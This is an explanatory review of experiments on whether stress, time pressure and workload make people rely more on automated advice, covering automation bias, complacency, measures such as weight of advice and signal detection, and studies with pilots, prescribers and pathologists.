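# Stress, time pressure and workload as causes of greater reliance on automated advice

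## What stress, time pressure and workload are, and how reliance is measured

Automated advice is a recommendation, alert or classification that a machine produces for a person who makes the decision. For example, a navigation app might propose a detour to a driver who is late for a flight. On an ordinary day the driver might glance at the map first, or remember that the bridge on that road closes on Sundays, but today the driver takes the detour without checking. The detour may well be faster, in which case skipping the check did no harm. Pilots, radar operators, doctors and content moderators work with the same kind of advice, often with far more at stake, and their employers generally count on them to check it. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied for decades whether people check less and accept more when they are busy, hurried or frightened. The question now bears on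 plans for human oversight of AI.

### Workload, time pressure and acute stress

People use the word "stress" for three different conditions. *Workload* is how much of a person's attention and working time their current tasks take up. *Simultaneous Classification of Both Mental Workload and Stress Level* (Bagheri and Power, 2022) describes it as a relation between a person's total mental capacity and the amount the task requires, so the same task can be a heavy load for a beginner and a light one for an expert. *Time pressure* is having less time than a person needs to make a decision carefully. *Acute stress* is a short-lived physical and mental reaction to a threat that the person may not be able to handle. The heart speeds up, the body releases the hormone cortisol, and the person feels anxious.

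Stress, time pressure and workload can each occur without the others. An accountant who sorts out a client's books a month before the deadline has a high workload but plenty of time and nothing to fear. A traveller who must pick one of two trains as the doors close has too little time, but the task is small, and there is no threat if another train leaves in ten minutes. A patient waiting for a biopsy result may be badly frightened while having nothing to do or decide.

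Bagheri and Power produced stress and workload separately in the laboratory. Eighteen people judged whether equations in remainder arithmetic were correct. Some equations were easy (dividing by 2, 5 or 10) and some were hard (dividing by 3, 4, 6 or 9). Before half of the blocks, participants watched a relaxing video. Before the other half, they learned that they would soon have to give a ten-minute speech to a panel of judges. Expecting the speech raised their heart rates and anxiety scores but had no significant effect on their ratings of effort, speed or accuracy. The hard equations raised their ratings of effort, slowed their answers and led to more mistakes, but had no significant effect on heart rate. Each equation stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so nobody faced a deadline. The study shows that workload and stress can occur separately, but not that they usually do,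 because the sample was small and the researchers deliberately kept the hard equations from being alarming.

*Development and Evaluation of the Chronic Time Pressure Inventory* divides time pressure into a shortage of time, which is a judgment that carries little emotion, and the feeling of being rushed, which brings worry and anxiety and so is closer to stress. Believing that time is short can affect performance by itself. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, people played a game in which they chose among decks of cards with different payoffs. Those told that the allotted time was usually too short did worse than those told that it was usually enough.

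Stress, time pressure and workload tend to occur together in real emergencies. *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance* notes that pilots in an emergency must carry out procedures they seldom practise, often "under high workload, time pressure, and ambiguous indications". Definitions of the terms also overlap. *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance*, a NASA review, lists workload as a possible stressor alongside heat, noise and fatigue. As *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* explains, the international standard ISO 10075-1 uses "mental stress" for all outside influences that affect a person mentally and "mental strain" for their effect on the person, so under the standard even a pleasant task counts as stress. Bodily measurements are also hard to tell apart, since pupil size, skin temperature and heart rhythm change in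 similar ways under stress and under heavy workload, according to *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation*. The distinction still matters in practice, because taking tasks away from a frightened person does not remove the threat, and extra time helps only someone who was short of it.

### Reliance and automation bias

Reliance means acting on automated advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, distinguishes reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person can rely on advice without trusting it, as when a driver with no map follows a navigation app they think poorly of. Over-reliance means acting on wrong advice that the person could have found to be wrong. Someone who has no way to check the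 advice, as can happen in an emergency, has not over-relied. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right.

Automation bias, one route to over-reliance, is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own search for information and judgment of it. The concept comes from work in the 1990s by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames Research Center and later San Francisco State University, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka described two kinds of error it causes. In a commission error, a person follows wrong automated advice without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. For example, a driver turns onto a closed bridge past a sign announcing the closure. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a driver stays on a flooded road because the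 app gave no warning.

One of Skitka's experiments shows how large the effect can be. Eighty students did a simplified flight task, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions on six more. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions, although the correct reading was on the screen.

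High trust does not explain this, because the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In a follow-up experiment, Skitka found that errors did not fall when participants were told they must verify every direction, when the display showed the word "Verify", or when a second crew member was present. Teaching people about commission and omission errors beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors.

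Nobody in these experiments was in danger, so automation bias can occur without an emergency. Researchers had mostly treated it separately from complacency, the habit of monitoring an automated system too little. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) proposed a single model that explains both through attention, which made the connection with workload explicit. They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a busy operator has more reason to neglect the machine than one with attention to spare. The term "automation bias" is now also used in AI policy. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that the bias can erode a user's ability to control an AI system.

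### Measures of reliance

The most direct measure is how often people accept wrong advice. An experimenter plants errors in the advice, keeps the correct information available, and counts how many errors people accept. If a participant follows 6 out of 20 wrong recommendations when calm and 12 out of 20 when hurried, over-reliance has doubled from 30% to 60%. Agreement with advice in general is a much weaker measure, as Raees and Papangelis point out, because the experimenter can't tell from it what the person would have done alone. For example, a driver who already planned to take a detour agrees with the app that recommends it, but doesn't rely on the app.

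Experimenters can also count how much information people open before they decide. Suppose a screen hides five test results behind buttons. A doctor opens four of them before accepting a suggested diagnosis on a quiet afternoon, but only one on a crowded night. The doctor has cut back on cross-checking, which means comparing automated advice with independent information before acting on it. The count shows this even if the diagnosis was right both times. But Skitka noted that people may follow wrong advice because they never looked at the contrary evidence, or because they looked and discounted it. The count can detect only the first problem, so someone who opens all five results and ignores them will seem careful.

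For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the driver first guesses 40 minutes to the airport, the app gives 60, and the driver settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A driver who settles on 55 has a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. People typically move somewhat less than halfway, which is often too little, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates tends to be more accurate than either one. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 under pressure could therefore be an improvement. The measure requires a first estimate before the advice appears. This is easy to arrange in a laboratory,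 and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a step-by-step procedure of this sort. In a control room, the alert often comes first, and the operator may never form an independent view.

Signal detection theory is a method for analyzing yes-or-no decisions. It separately measures a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong and their general readiness to say yes. The table gives invented results for three people who each judge 100 right and 100 wrong recommendations.

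| Participant | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Ability to tell them apart (d′) | Leaning (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80 | 20 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Hurried and readier to agree | 91 | 37 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Hurried and less discerning | 63 | 37 | 0.7 | 0 |

Both hurried participants accept 37 wrong recommendations, so a count of errors would treat them as alike. One tells good advice from bad as well as the calm participant does but accepts advice more readily, so this participant also accepts more of the good advice. The other has lost some of the ability to tell good advice from bad. That ability is measured by d′, and the leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice is measured by c. Both are calculated from the acceptance rates. If H is the share of right advice accepted, F is the share of wrong advice accepted, and z converts a share into standard deviations on the bell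 curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. A negative c means a leaning towards acceptance.

Experiments show both kinds of change. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, had 131 students choose uncrewed vehicles for 200 missions with the help of an aid that was right 75% of the time. The students used the advice more accurately when they were shown more of the reasoning behind it. Labelling some advice as less certain made them more reluctant to agree with it. They rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, and the labels did not improve overall accuracy.

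### Impaired judgment or saved effort

One of the two main explanations for why people under pressure might rely more on automated advice is that pressure impairs judgment. An overloaded or frightened person has less attention to spare and may fix on a few central cues, which psychologists call attentional narrowing. They are likely to notice a flashing recommendation and miss a gauge at the edge of the panel that contradicts it. The evidence for impairment by workload is fairly direct. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) found that pilots answered more slowly and less accurately as they had to hold more in memory. The effects of stress are less predictable. In *Facing successfully high mental workload and stressors*, people did a very hard mental task about equally well with and without the threat of unpleasant sounds, though the threat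 may have been too mild to disturb them. Anxiety doesn't always push people towards machines either. In a review, *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) report that anxious people seek more advice from other people, while people who are anxious about technology find AI advisors less useful and less acceptable.

The rival explanation is that people sensibly skip checks that take more effort than they are worth. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, q the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss from acting on the error, and C the loss from checking, including whatever the person neglects in the meantime. Checking is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than C. If the app is wrong one time in 20, a wrong detour wastes 40 minutes, and a look at the map always exposes the mistake, then looking saves two minutes on average. That justifies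 a ten-second glance but not a five-minute stop at the roadside. C is higher for busy people, because they have more to neglect, and for hurried people, because they have less time, so checking less can be the right response.

Tatasciore and colleagues draw on theories of this kind, in which people look where they expect to find the most valuable information. The students in their study did take longer over the advice labelled less certain, and they rated their workload higher on those missions. Checking advice is itself work, so when workload and reliance change together, either one could be causing the change in the other.

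The two explanations differ over which checks people give up. An emergency makes it harder to spare time for checking, but it also usually makes errors more harmful, and may make them more likely if the machine is working in conditions its designers did not foresee. People who save effort sensibly should drop the checks that matter least and keep those that guard against disaster, whereas people whose judgment has suffered will miss important checks along with trivial ones. Signal detection scores alone cannot show which explanation is right, because someone who skips a check for good reasons also has less information and so becomes worse at telling right advice from wrong. Experiments with deadlines come closer, since they directly change how much time people can spare for checking. Both explanations may also hold at once. A crew may weigh the effort of checking against its benefits quite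 reasonably and still badly misjudge how likely the system is to be wrong, for example by assuming that a system that performed well in hundreds of drills will do as well in its first real attack.

In either case, more reliance does harm only when the advice is wrong. Skipping a check on correct advice leaves the decision as good as it was and frees time for something else. In Skitka's study, students with the aid responded correctly to about 83 of the 88 events where it worked properly, and students without it to about 72. On the other 12 events, students with the aid responded correctly to about 6, and those without it to about 12. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, 89 to 84, despite their automation bias.

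Whether greater reliance improves decisions depends on how often the advice is right when people rely on it. If the advice is right nine times in ten, the hurried participant in the table who was readier to agree decides correctly in 88% of cases, compared with 80% for the calm participant. If the advice is right only half the time, the hurried participant's accuracy falls to 77%, while the calm participant's stays at 80%.

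## Experiments on what busy or threatened people stop checking

The oldest experiments on stress and attention involved no automated advice, because machines gave little of it at the time, but they show what kind of information frightened people overlook. Experiments on workload are more relevant, because in many of them people had to monitor an automated system while doing something else.

### Attention under threat

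In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the number of cues a person uses at once. A cue is any information that could guide action, such as a gauge reading, a warning tone or a colleague's remark. On Easterbrook's account, people drop the least relevant cues first. A slightly nervous driver looking for a turning may do better than a relaxed one, because the nervous driver stops noticing shop windows. If arousal keeps rising once the irrelevant cues are gone, the driver drops relevant ones and misses a cyclist. Performance should therefore decline sooner on tasks that depend on many cues than on tasks that depend on one or two.

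*Cognitive tunneling* (1983) treats the "tunnel vision" of people under stress as a narrowing of attention, not of the visual field. On that view, a person can overlook something directly in front of them if they regard it as secondary.

Weltman, Smith and Egstrom looked for such narrowing in 1971 with a simulated dive. They put people in a pressure chamber and led them to believe the pressure was rising to that of a 60-foot dive, although it never changed. The participants worked on a central visual task while watching for lights at the edge of their view. They did the central task about as well as a comparison group who had no reason to think they were diving, but they detected fewer of the lights.

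In Giora Keinan's 1987 experiment, 101 undergraduates used a computer to solve problems that required looking through a set of alternatives and picking one. Some faced a threat of electric shock that they could control, some faced a threat they could not control, and the rest faced no threat. The threatened students more often answered before looking at every alternative, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the threat made no difference. How students scanned the alternatives was correlated with whether they answered correctly.

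Keinan set no time limit, so a shortage of time cannot explain the early answers. But it is not quite clear whether threat impaired the students' judgment, because those who expected a shock may have answered early just to end the session.

Narrowed attention could interfere with cross-checking by making people miss the second source. A frightened nurse might see the dose that an infusion pump recommends in large digits and overlook the body weight on the patient's chart that makes it far too high. Keinan's result suggests that the order of options could also matter. If threatened people tend to settle on an answer before they have seen all the options, a recommendation that appears first has an advantage over later ones.

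But neither experiment involved automated advice, and narrowed attention favours whatever the person treats as central, which may not be the machine. A nurse absorbed in a patient's breathing might miss a correct alarm from the pump, and so rely on the machine too little. The US Navy's investigators named "task fixation" as a possible factor when the cruiser Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, but whether fixation would have made the crew rely more on their machines depends on what they were fixated on.

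It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to experts in real danger, and few well-controlled studies have tested expert pilots under stress. In *Effects of Acute Stress on Aircrew Performance*, Dismukes, Goldsmith and Kochan note that researchers have induced "stress" with noise, heat, shocks, social threat and heavy workload, which may not all work through the same psychological mechanism. They also distinguish a challenge from a threat. People who feel able to cope with a difficult situation concentrate on it and may perform better. When they doubt that they can cope, they become anxious, which degrades attention and working memory. Dismukes and colleagues identified 212 crew errors in 12 airline accidents, but could not separate the effects of stress from those of workload, time pressure and unfamiliar conditions.

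### Automation failures and competing tasks

The evidence on workload is more direct. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while also watching for malfunctions that an automated system missed. For some people the system caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, while for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at detecting its failures. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the system's reliability varied.

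*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report on the same kind of experiment, describes a test in which 24 adults watched four meters for temperature and pressure. The pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale, and in a malfunction one drifted off centre. If the automation caught the drift, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. Of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, the more reliable version of the automation caught 14 and the less reliable version caught nine.

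From the second block onwards, people whose automation varied in reliability caught significantly more failures than people whose automation stayed constant. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did not reach the other group's level.

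Heavy workload is only part of the explanation. The people with varying automation had just as much steering and fuel management to do, yet they caught most of the failures. Competing tasks seem to make it possible for people to neglect checking, which becomes likely when the machine is steady and familiar. Parasuraman and colleagues drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and stop revising that view if it keeps behaving the same way. Langer listed routine, repetition and extremes of workload among the conditions that encourage this.

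Neglecting the meters can be defended, up to a point, as a sensible way to save effort. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, so someone who gave the meters little attention was partly following instructions. They also said that the automation was imperfect and that participants had to catch what it missed. But people who save effort sensibly should check an unreliable machine more often than a reliable one. Among participants with constant automation, those whose system missed seven malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from those whose system missed two. The groups were small, so a modest difference could have gone undetected, but the result still fits badly with the idea that participants adjusted their checks to the chance of an error.

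In another experiment in the 1992 report, people shifted their attention from the automated task to the tasks they still did themselves. They steered more accurately when the computer took over the monitoring or the fuel, and monitored more accurately when it took over the steering or the fuel. They supervised the automated task less well. The researchers planted small deviations in its behaviour, and participants later reported half of them for steering, 40% for monitoring and 25% for fuel management, the most complex task. Participants may have noticed some of the other deviations but forgotten them, since they reported only after finishing a block.

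All of these results concern omission errors, and they measure whether participants detected a problem, not whether they looked for one. A participant who glanced at the right meter but didn't notice the drift would count the same as one who never glanced at it. Still, a drifting pointer was easy to see when there was nothing else to do, so the more natural reading of the misses is that participants neglected the meters.

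### Whether a second person helps

Adding a second crew member, an obvious remedy for overload, did not reduce errors in Skitka's follow-up experiment. In the experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, and both were responsible for watching the gauges, the map and the automated aid. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong directions.

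Skitka gave each second student 75 two-digit multiplication problems to work through during the flight, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs may have done no better because the second student was too busy to check, or because each student left the checking to the other, an effect psychologists have often observed and call social loafing. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because no pair had a co-pilot who only watched the instruments. It does resemble a real cockpit, where both pilots usually have other work. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center also found automation bias in two-person crews of trained pilots, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

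Skitka tested whether people who follow wrong advice overlook the contrary evidence or dismiss it. She asked 70 students to imagine that they were flying a twin-engined airliner and heard a bang. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then made 18 choices in which the stated reliability of each source varied. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their average was 0.01. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and the distance to the nearest airport made no difference.

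People who have both readings in front of them show no general preference for the machine. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had followed wrong directions mainly because they did not check the gauges and the map. One would expect workload to disrupt this checking, since it takes time and attention. But the students in this scenario had no other tasks and faced no real danger, because the shutdown was only described on paper. The finding therefore leaves open how people weigh conflicting readings during a real engine fire.

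Later experiments recorded what participants checked. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis. Participants could verify most diagnoses by opening between two and four readings, each of which stayed on the screen for ten seconds. They also had side tasks, such as recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. In earlier studies with this kind of system, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a wrong diagnosis. Most of those who did had not opened all the readings they needed.

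A minority had opened all the readings and still made an error. Manzey and colleagues distinguish people who see that a reading contradicts the aid but decide to trust the aid anyway from people who look at the reading without taking it in. More time or a lighter workload would help someone who had skipped a reading and might help someone who looked without taking it in, but would do little for someone who had understood the evidence and overruled it.

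The same article describes a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which one version of an automated aid carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it, and another left the repair to the operator. Operators with the more automated version spent longer checking its diagnoses. They had fewer actions to carry out, which may have left them more time to check, but they also had a fixed interval to veto the repair. Manzey and colleagues caution that this difference in time pressure makes the result hard to interpret.

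### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

Doctors who prescribe on a computer often see automated alerts that a drug may harm the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases, each including a drug that the patient should not have. Some cases had no alerts, some had correct alerts, and the rest had a false alert about a safe drug but none about the dangerous one. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong, and the experimenters told them always to double-check with a standard drug reference, which they could open from the same screen.

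The researchers also varied how much the students had to consider. A simple case had six pieces of information, including three drugs to prescribe, while a complex case had 17, including eight drugs. The table gives the share of students who made each kind of error.

| Alerts | Missed the dangerous drug, simple case | Missed the dangerous drug, complex case | Withheld the safe drug, simple case | Withheld the safe drug, complex case |
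|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 48.3% | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Correct | 7.5% | 9.2% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Wrong | 79.2% | 75.0% | 69.2% | 64.2% |

Students made far fewer errors with correct alerts and far more with wrong ones. Neither the complexity of a case nor interruptions made a significant difference to either kind of error. The researchers tested interruptions by stopping students partway through some simple cases to make them calculate a dose.

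This result may not count against the idea that busier people rely more on automation, because the manipulation may have been too weak to show an effect. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous drug almost as often in simple cases as in complex ones, so the additional information does not seem to have made the error much harder to find. The interruption came only after a student had opened drug information, so it affected only people who had already begun to check something. It could not show whether a ward full of interruptions stops doctors from opening drug information at all. With wrong alerts, nearly four in five students already missed the dangerous drug in simple cases, which left limited room for complexity to increase the misses.

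The group also measured checking more directly, by examining which references the students had opened. Fewer students looked up the relevant drug when the alerts were wrong than when there were no alerts. Students who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors of both kinds. The presence of alerts, rather than an increase in workload, caused the drop in checking.

### How hard the advice is to verify

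Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the experiments and found automation bias even when people had only one task. Many researchers had assumed that it occurs only when people have several tasks at once, as in the flight simulators. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the underlying factor is cognitive load, which can come from handling several tasks or from making one difficult check.

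The effort a check takes helps to reconcile the findings. Glancing at a meter takes almost no effort, so people with no other duties keep doing it, and only competition from other tasks makes them stop. A person verifying a diagnosis may have to repeat most of the diagnostic work, which can be too much even for someone with nothing else to do. This difference in effort may also explain part of the prescribing result. A student had to look up only one drug to test a false warning, whether the case listed three drugs or eight, so complexity didn't make that check harder. This doesn't account for the dangerous drugs that students missed, since without an alert they would have to examine every drug on the list.

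The review's conclusion is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established result. Lyell and Coiera found that studies reported automation bias in very different ways, and that few reported whether it was statistically significant against a control condition. The experiments they compared also differed in many ways besides the difficulty of verification.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

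The radiologists could see the image throughout, but they could check the suggestion only by reading the image themselves. That is harder for beginners, so a larger drop among them would be expected if difficult checks encourage reliance, but also if beginners simply had less confidence in their own opinion. The experiment did not compare busy radiologists with unhurried ones, so it does not show how much larger the drop would be with a crowded reading list.

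### Difficult tasks and agreement with the machine

Several studies have found that people rely more on algorithms when a task is hard, but this is not evidence that they check the advice less. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, ran three online experiments with about 1,500 people in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, received advice, and gave a second estimate. The advice was labeled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number, whatever the label.

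In the first experiment, people gave advice more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones, by about 0.15 on the weight-of-advice scale. Labelling the advice as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd raised its weight by about 0.11 overall. In all three experiments, the algorithm's advantage over the crowd was larger on hard photographs, by slightly less than 0.04. For someone whose first estimate was 100 people below the advice, that difference would move the final estimate only about four people closer to it.

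These results may not reflect a failure to check. People's own estimates were less accurate on hard photographs, and moving towards a correct number improved them. Participants also had nothing to check the advice against except the photograph itself. In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number, and people gave that advice less weight, particularly when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, so they could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent. The one faint sign of reduced effort comes from the first experiment. Both groups took about as long over the first photograph, but over the course of the experiment people who received algorithmic advice spent slightly less time on their initial estimates than people who received advice from the crowd, perhaps because they had begun to wait for the answer.

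Other studies of difficulty have produced conflicting results. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier experiments had found either no effect of difficulty on people's preference for algorithms or less reliance on harder tasks. People's beliefs about a task may matter as much as the task itself. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which participants searching images used an automated aid more when the experimenters called the search difficult, regardless of its actual difficulty. When a search labelled difficult also carried a larger reward, participants tended to rely more on themselves. Emergencies are both difficult and important, so their difficulty would tend to increase reliance on an aid while their importance would tend to reduce it.

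Zhang and colleagues' own experiment provides some evidence about checking because it recorded how long people took to answer. Thirty-six students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse, with advice that was right 82% of the time, advice that was right half the time, or no advice. Wrong advice slowed their answers, which suggests that many of them compared it with the shape and noticed the conflict. Students also took longer with advice that was right half the time than with no advice. Difficult shapes slowed them down too, but they had only one task and faced no threat.

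Zhang and colleagues left out of their main analysis four students who had been right less than half the time on difficult shapes when the better aid was wrong. They took these scores as a sign of inattention to the task. Very heavy reliance on the aid would produce the same scores, so the exclusion may have removed the students who had stopped checking altogether.

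## Experiments with deadlines and automated advice

An experimenter can use a deadline to shorten the time available while keeping the task, the advice and the information the same, whereas making the task harder or adding other tasks changes several things at once. Most experiments with deadlines have found that people follow automated advice more when hurried. Fewer have found that hurried people accept more of its mistakes, and some have found no change in reliance.

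### Reliable and unreliable aids

Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to detect targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid. They varied the time available and the reliability of the aid. People under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid than people who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. Time pressure improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was less reliable. Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might help people who rely too little on highly reliable aids.

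An invented example shows how the same habit can have opposite results. Suppose a drone operator must say whether each of 100 images contains a vehicle. Working alone, the operator gets 80% of images right with plenty of time and 70% in a hurry. With an aid, the operator adopts its answer on some images and judges the others alone. If r is the share of images on which the operator adopts the aid's answer, a is the aid's accuracy and s is the operator's own accuracy, then

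overall accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × s

The table compares an aid that is right 95% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time.

| Operator | Correct with the 95% aid | Correct with the 60% aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unhurried, adopts the aid's answer on 40 images | 86 | 72 |
| Hurried, still adopts it on 40 images | 80 | 66 |
| Hurried, adopts it on 80 images | 90 | 62 |

Hurry makes the operator's own judgments worse, which lowers the score by six images with either aid. It also makes the operator rely more on the aid, which raises the score by ten images if the aid is good and lowers it by four if the aid is bad. With the bad aid, the score falls from 72 to 62, but only four of those ten images are lost to over-reliance. A fall in overall performance, like the one Rice and colleagues observed with their less reliable aid, therefore doesn't measure the harm done by the extra reliance.

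In this example, more reliance helps whenever the aid is more accurate than the operator at that moment. An aid that was right 75% of the time would be worse than the unhurried operator but better than the hurried one, so it would make sense to use it more as time ran short. The example assumes that the operator picks the 40 or 80 images at random. Someone who followed the aid only when unsure could do better than these figures.

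Rice and Keller found in another 2009 experiment that people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a follow-up that also varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped mainly with the hard ones. This is what the formula would predict, because a person who spots 95% of easy targets even in a hurry gains nothing from an aid that is 95% reliable.

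### Searches in which hurry brought no benefit

Other researchers have looked for the same benefit without finding it. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, had 45 novices search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives. Some had ten seconds per image and others five. Participants could see the image only through a small window moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they had inspected. For half of the images, an aid indicated whether the bag contained a threat. It was right 85% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes were false alarms.

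Hurried people were right on 83.7% of images, compared with 90.4% for unhurried people, and inspected less of the bags that held no weapon. But the deadline hurt performance about as much with the aid as without it, so there was no sign that hurried people relied on the aid more. Rieger and colleagues point out that earlier experiments had used much tighter deadlines. Their own task was also fairly easy and their aid only moderately good. People scored 88.3% without the aid and 86.3% with it, so they had little reason to rely on it.

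That explanation fits the unhurried participants better than the hurried ones. On a measure of the ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without, the aid scored 2.59, unhurried people 2.81 and hurried people 1.96. Hurried people might therefore have done better by relying on the aid more, as someone sensibly saving effort would, but apparently they did not rely on it more. They may not have realised that doing so could help, because the experimenters had told them only that the aid could miss threats or raise false alarms.

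Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, had people search simulated medical images for target letters. Time pressure made people worse at the task when they worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. They searched less of the image when hurried, and also when they had the aid, which suggests they followed its advice without checking it thoroughly. Even so, people with the aid always did worse than the aid would have done by itself, which may be because they sometimes overruled correct advice even though they checked less.

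### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

Most participants in these experiments were not experts, but Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work with pathology samples, including 25 pathologists. Just over half had more than 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue image that were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can give a false negative if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

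Participants first judged 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI model's estimates on the screen. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real model, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI improved the estimates overall. Without it, participants were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points when unhurried and 15.3 under the countdown. With it, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2 points. Mean reliance on the AI was also higher under the countdown, at 0.54 compared with 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is closely related to the weight of advice. The difference was statistically significant.

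Rosbach and colleagues counted how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgment. They called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, as the true figure. In 38 of the 560 judgments made with AI, or about 7%, a participant who had been correct followed the model's advice to the wrong side. In another 29, a participant who had been wrong followed the advice to the correct side. The 7% is a share of all assisted judgments, including those in which the model was right, so the rate among judgments with wrong advice must be higher.

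These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, occurring in 19 of 280 judgments in each condition. But when a judgment was reversed, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it.

Rosbach and colleagues attribute the larger errors to greater reliance. Suppose the true figure for an image is 20%, a pathologist's first estimate is 22%, and the model gives 60%. A pathologist who moves 0.48 of the way to the model's figure ends at about 40%, and one who moves 0.54 of the way ends at about 42.5%. Both estimates cross the 25% line, so each counts as one overturned judgment, but the second error is larger. Extra reliance adds to the count only when it moves an estimate across the line that would not otherwise have crossed it.

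Greater reliance probably doesn't fully explain the larger errors. Even if the first estimate and the advice were 100 points apart, at opposite ends of the scale, a rise of 0.06 in reliance would move the answer by only six points, and the average error grew by more than eight. Reliance may have risen more than usual in these cases, or the pathologists' own estimates may have been worse. The difference may also be due to chance, since each average comes from only 19 judgments that varied widely, and the researchers did not test it for significance. They also warn that there may have been too few overturned judgments to detect a change in how often they happened.

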